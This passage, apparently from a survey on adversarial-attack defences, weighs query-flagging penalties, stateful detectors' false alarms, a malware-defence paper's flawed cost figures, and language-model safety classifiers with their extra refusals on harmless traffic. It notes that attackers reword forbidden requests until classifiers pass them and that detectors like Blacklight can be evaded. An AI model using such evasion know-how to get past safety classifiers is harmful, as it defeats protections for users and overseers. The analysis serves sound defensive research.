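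Researchers guess from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flag costs an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries. Whether a stealthy attack costs less overall can depend on where the true figure falls in that range. The table applies their formula to HopSkipJump on ImageNet, using the number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 change of 10. Costs are in units of one ordinary query.

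| Version | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost if a flag equals 1,000 queries | Cost if a flag equals 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,752 | 953 | 0.95 million | 9.5 million |
| Stealthy | 1.13 million | about 611 | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

The stealthy version costs more at the lower estimate and less at the higher one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises Debenedetti and colleagues for overlooking the cost of queries that aren't flagged. The criticism applies to their main comparisons, which count only flagged queries, but it is a little unfair because their formula includes that cost and they call their ℓ2 attacks likely impractical. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects instead that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

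Penalties for flagged queries appeal to defenders because they don't change the classifier or its clean accuracy. But they work only when a failed attempt looks like a violation. A general labelling service has no reason to suspend a customer who submits pictures of skiers. Substitute models also weaken the penalty by reducing the number of queries an attack needs. If an attack on a content filter took 2.9 queries on average, as the 2022 attack on Google's service did, only about two of them would fail, well short of seven violations. Customers may also face the same penalties as attackers if the filter flags their harmless pictures.

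### Ten million harmless queries a day

Small error rates become large numbers on a busy service. Suppose customers send ten million harmless queries a day:

- A stateful detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% refuses 10,000 of them.
- A defence that lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point gives 100,000 more wrong labels.

The detector therefore affects a tenth as many queries. A refusal is also easier to deal with, because the customer knows that something went wrong and can try again or ask a person. A customer who gets a wrong label may never find out. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would affect as many queries as the other defence. Park and colleagues found rates of 18% to 26% on film frames, and on traffic like that the detector would refuse around two million queries a day.

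The usefulness of the alarms depends on how many attacks there are. Suppose the service faces 100 attacks a day and the detector flags 96% of attack queries.

| Queries per attack | Attack queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 480,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 20 | 1,920 | 10,000 | 16% |

Against short attacks, five alarms in six would involve an innocent customer, which strengthens the case against automatic bans. Even the estimate that 16% of alarms would involve an attacker is optimistic, because the detector with the 96% detection rate took about 20 queries to raise its first alarm, and many DPAttack searches would be over by then. Blacklight reacts sooner, but a version of DPAttack adapted to it succeeded on 43% of ImageNet pictures within 100 queries without setting off an alarm.

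The same reasoning applies to a defence that lowers accuracy. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary wrong label, a one-point loss is worthwhile only if the defence stops more than 100,000 successful attacks a day. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm, stopping 100 a day is enough. A company could work this out from its own records, but outsiders can't, because they don't know how many attacks it receives.

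### Malware detection

Malware detectors classify files as harmful or harmless. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) tests a defence for them that resembles selective activation. It runs the classifier ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. If they vary a lot, it rounds the file's features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second classifier, which uses simpler features of the file.

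They trained on 600,000 Windows files and tested on 200,000. The first attack column averages white-box attacks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Malware detected, no attack | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 93.0% | 72.3% |
| Their defence | 91.0% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 91.8% | 28.6% |

Of the query attacks, Square Attack succeeded on 24.3% of files with an average of 2,847 queries, and HopSkipJump on 18.7% with an average of 1,923. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that the defence makes such attacks take much more effort. But they don't report either attack on the undefended classifier, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the difficulty comes from the defence. The query limits were also fairly low, at 5,000 and 3,000.

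The loss of 0.4 points in clean accuracy is small next to the classifier's existing errors. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi define clean accuracy as the share of benign samples classified correctly. Taken literally, that definition implies that if the classifier scanned ten million harmless files a day, it would raise 860,000 false alarms without the defence and 900,000 with it. A security team could hardly use either version without further checks.

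The paper's calculation of running costs is wrong. It puts the undefended classifier at $133 per million files, which is the price of renting the graphics processor for a whole day. At the measured speed, the classifier processes a million files in 49 seconds, for about 8 cents. The defence takes 1.76 times as long, which raises the cost to about 13 cents, not counting feature extraction. The paper also assumes that adversarial training multiplies the normal running time by ten, although the extra computation normally happens during training. The results in the table therefore support adversarial training more strongly than the paper suggests, if a company can accept missing slightly more malware.

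The files and the attacks both come from a laboratory. The test files date from 2019. Most of the attacks change a list of numbers that describes a file, which is easier than changing a working program. When Chaudhary and Doppalpudi required the altered file to keep working, 24.9% of attacks succeeded.

### Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that run chatbots face a similar trade-off between stopping attackers and serving ordinary customers. Some use separate classifiers to check users' requests and the language model's answers. An attacker who rewords a forbidden request until it passes is also searching by queries, but with no limit on how much the request can change.

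The AI company Anthropic published figures for such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of real traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 more refusals a day on ten million daily requests. Running the model took 23.7% more computing.

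Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. This helped cut compute to a fortieth of what running a full classifier on every exchange would use. Selective activation works on the same principle, which here seems to have reduced both refusals and compute.

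These rates come from real traffic, so they are a better guide to the effect on customers than accuracy on a test set. But some of the requests may have been rightly refused, so the share of harmless requests refused could be lower. The classifiers also focus on a narrow range of subjects, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. A filter for a more common subject, such as medicine or computer security, could easily refuse more harmless requests at the same level of protection.
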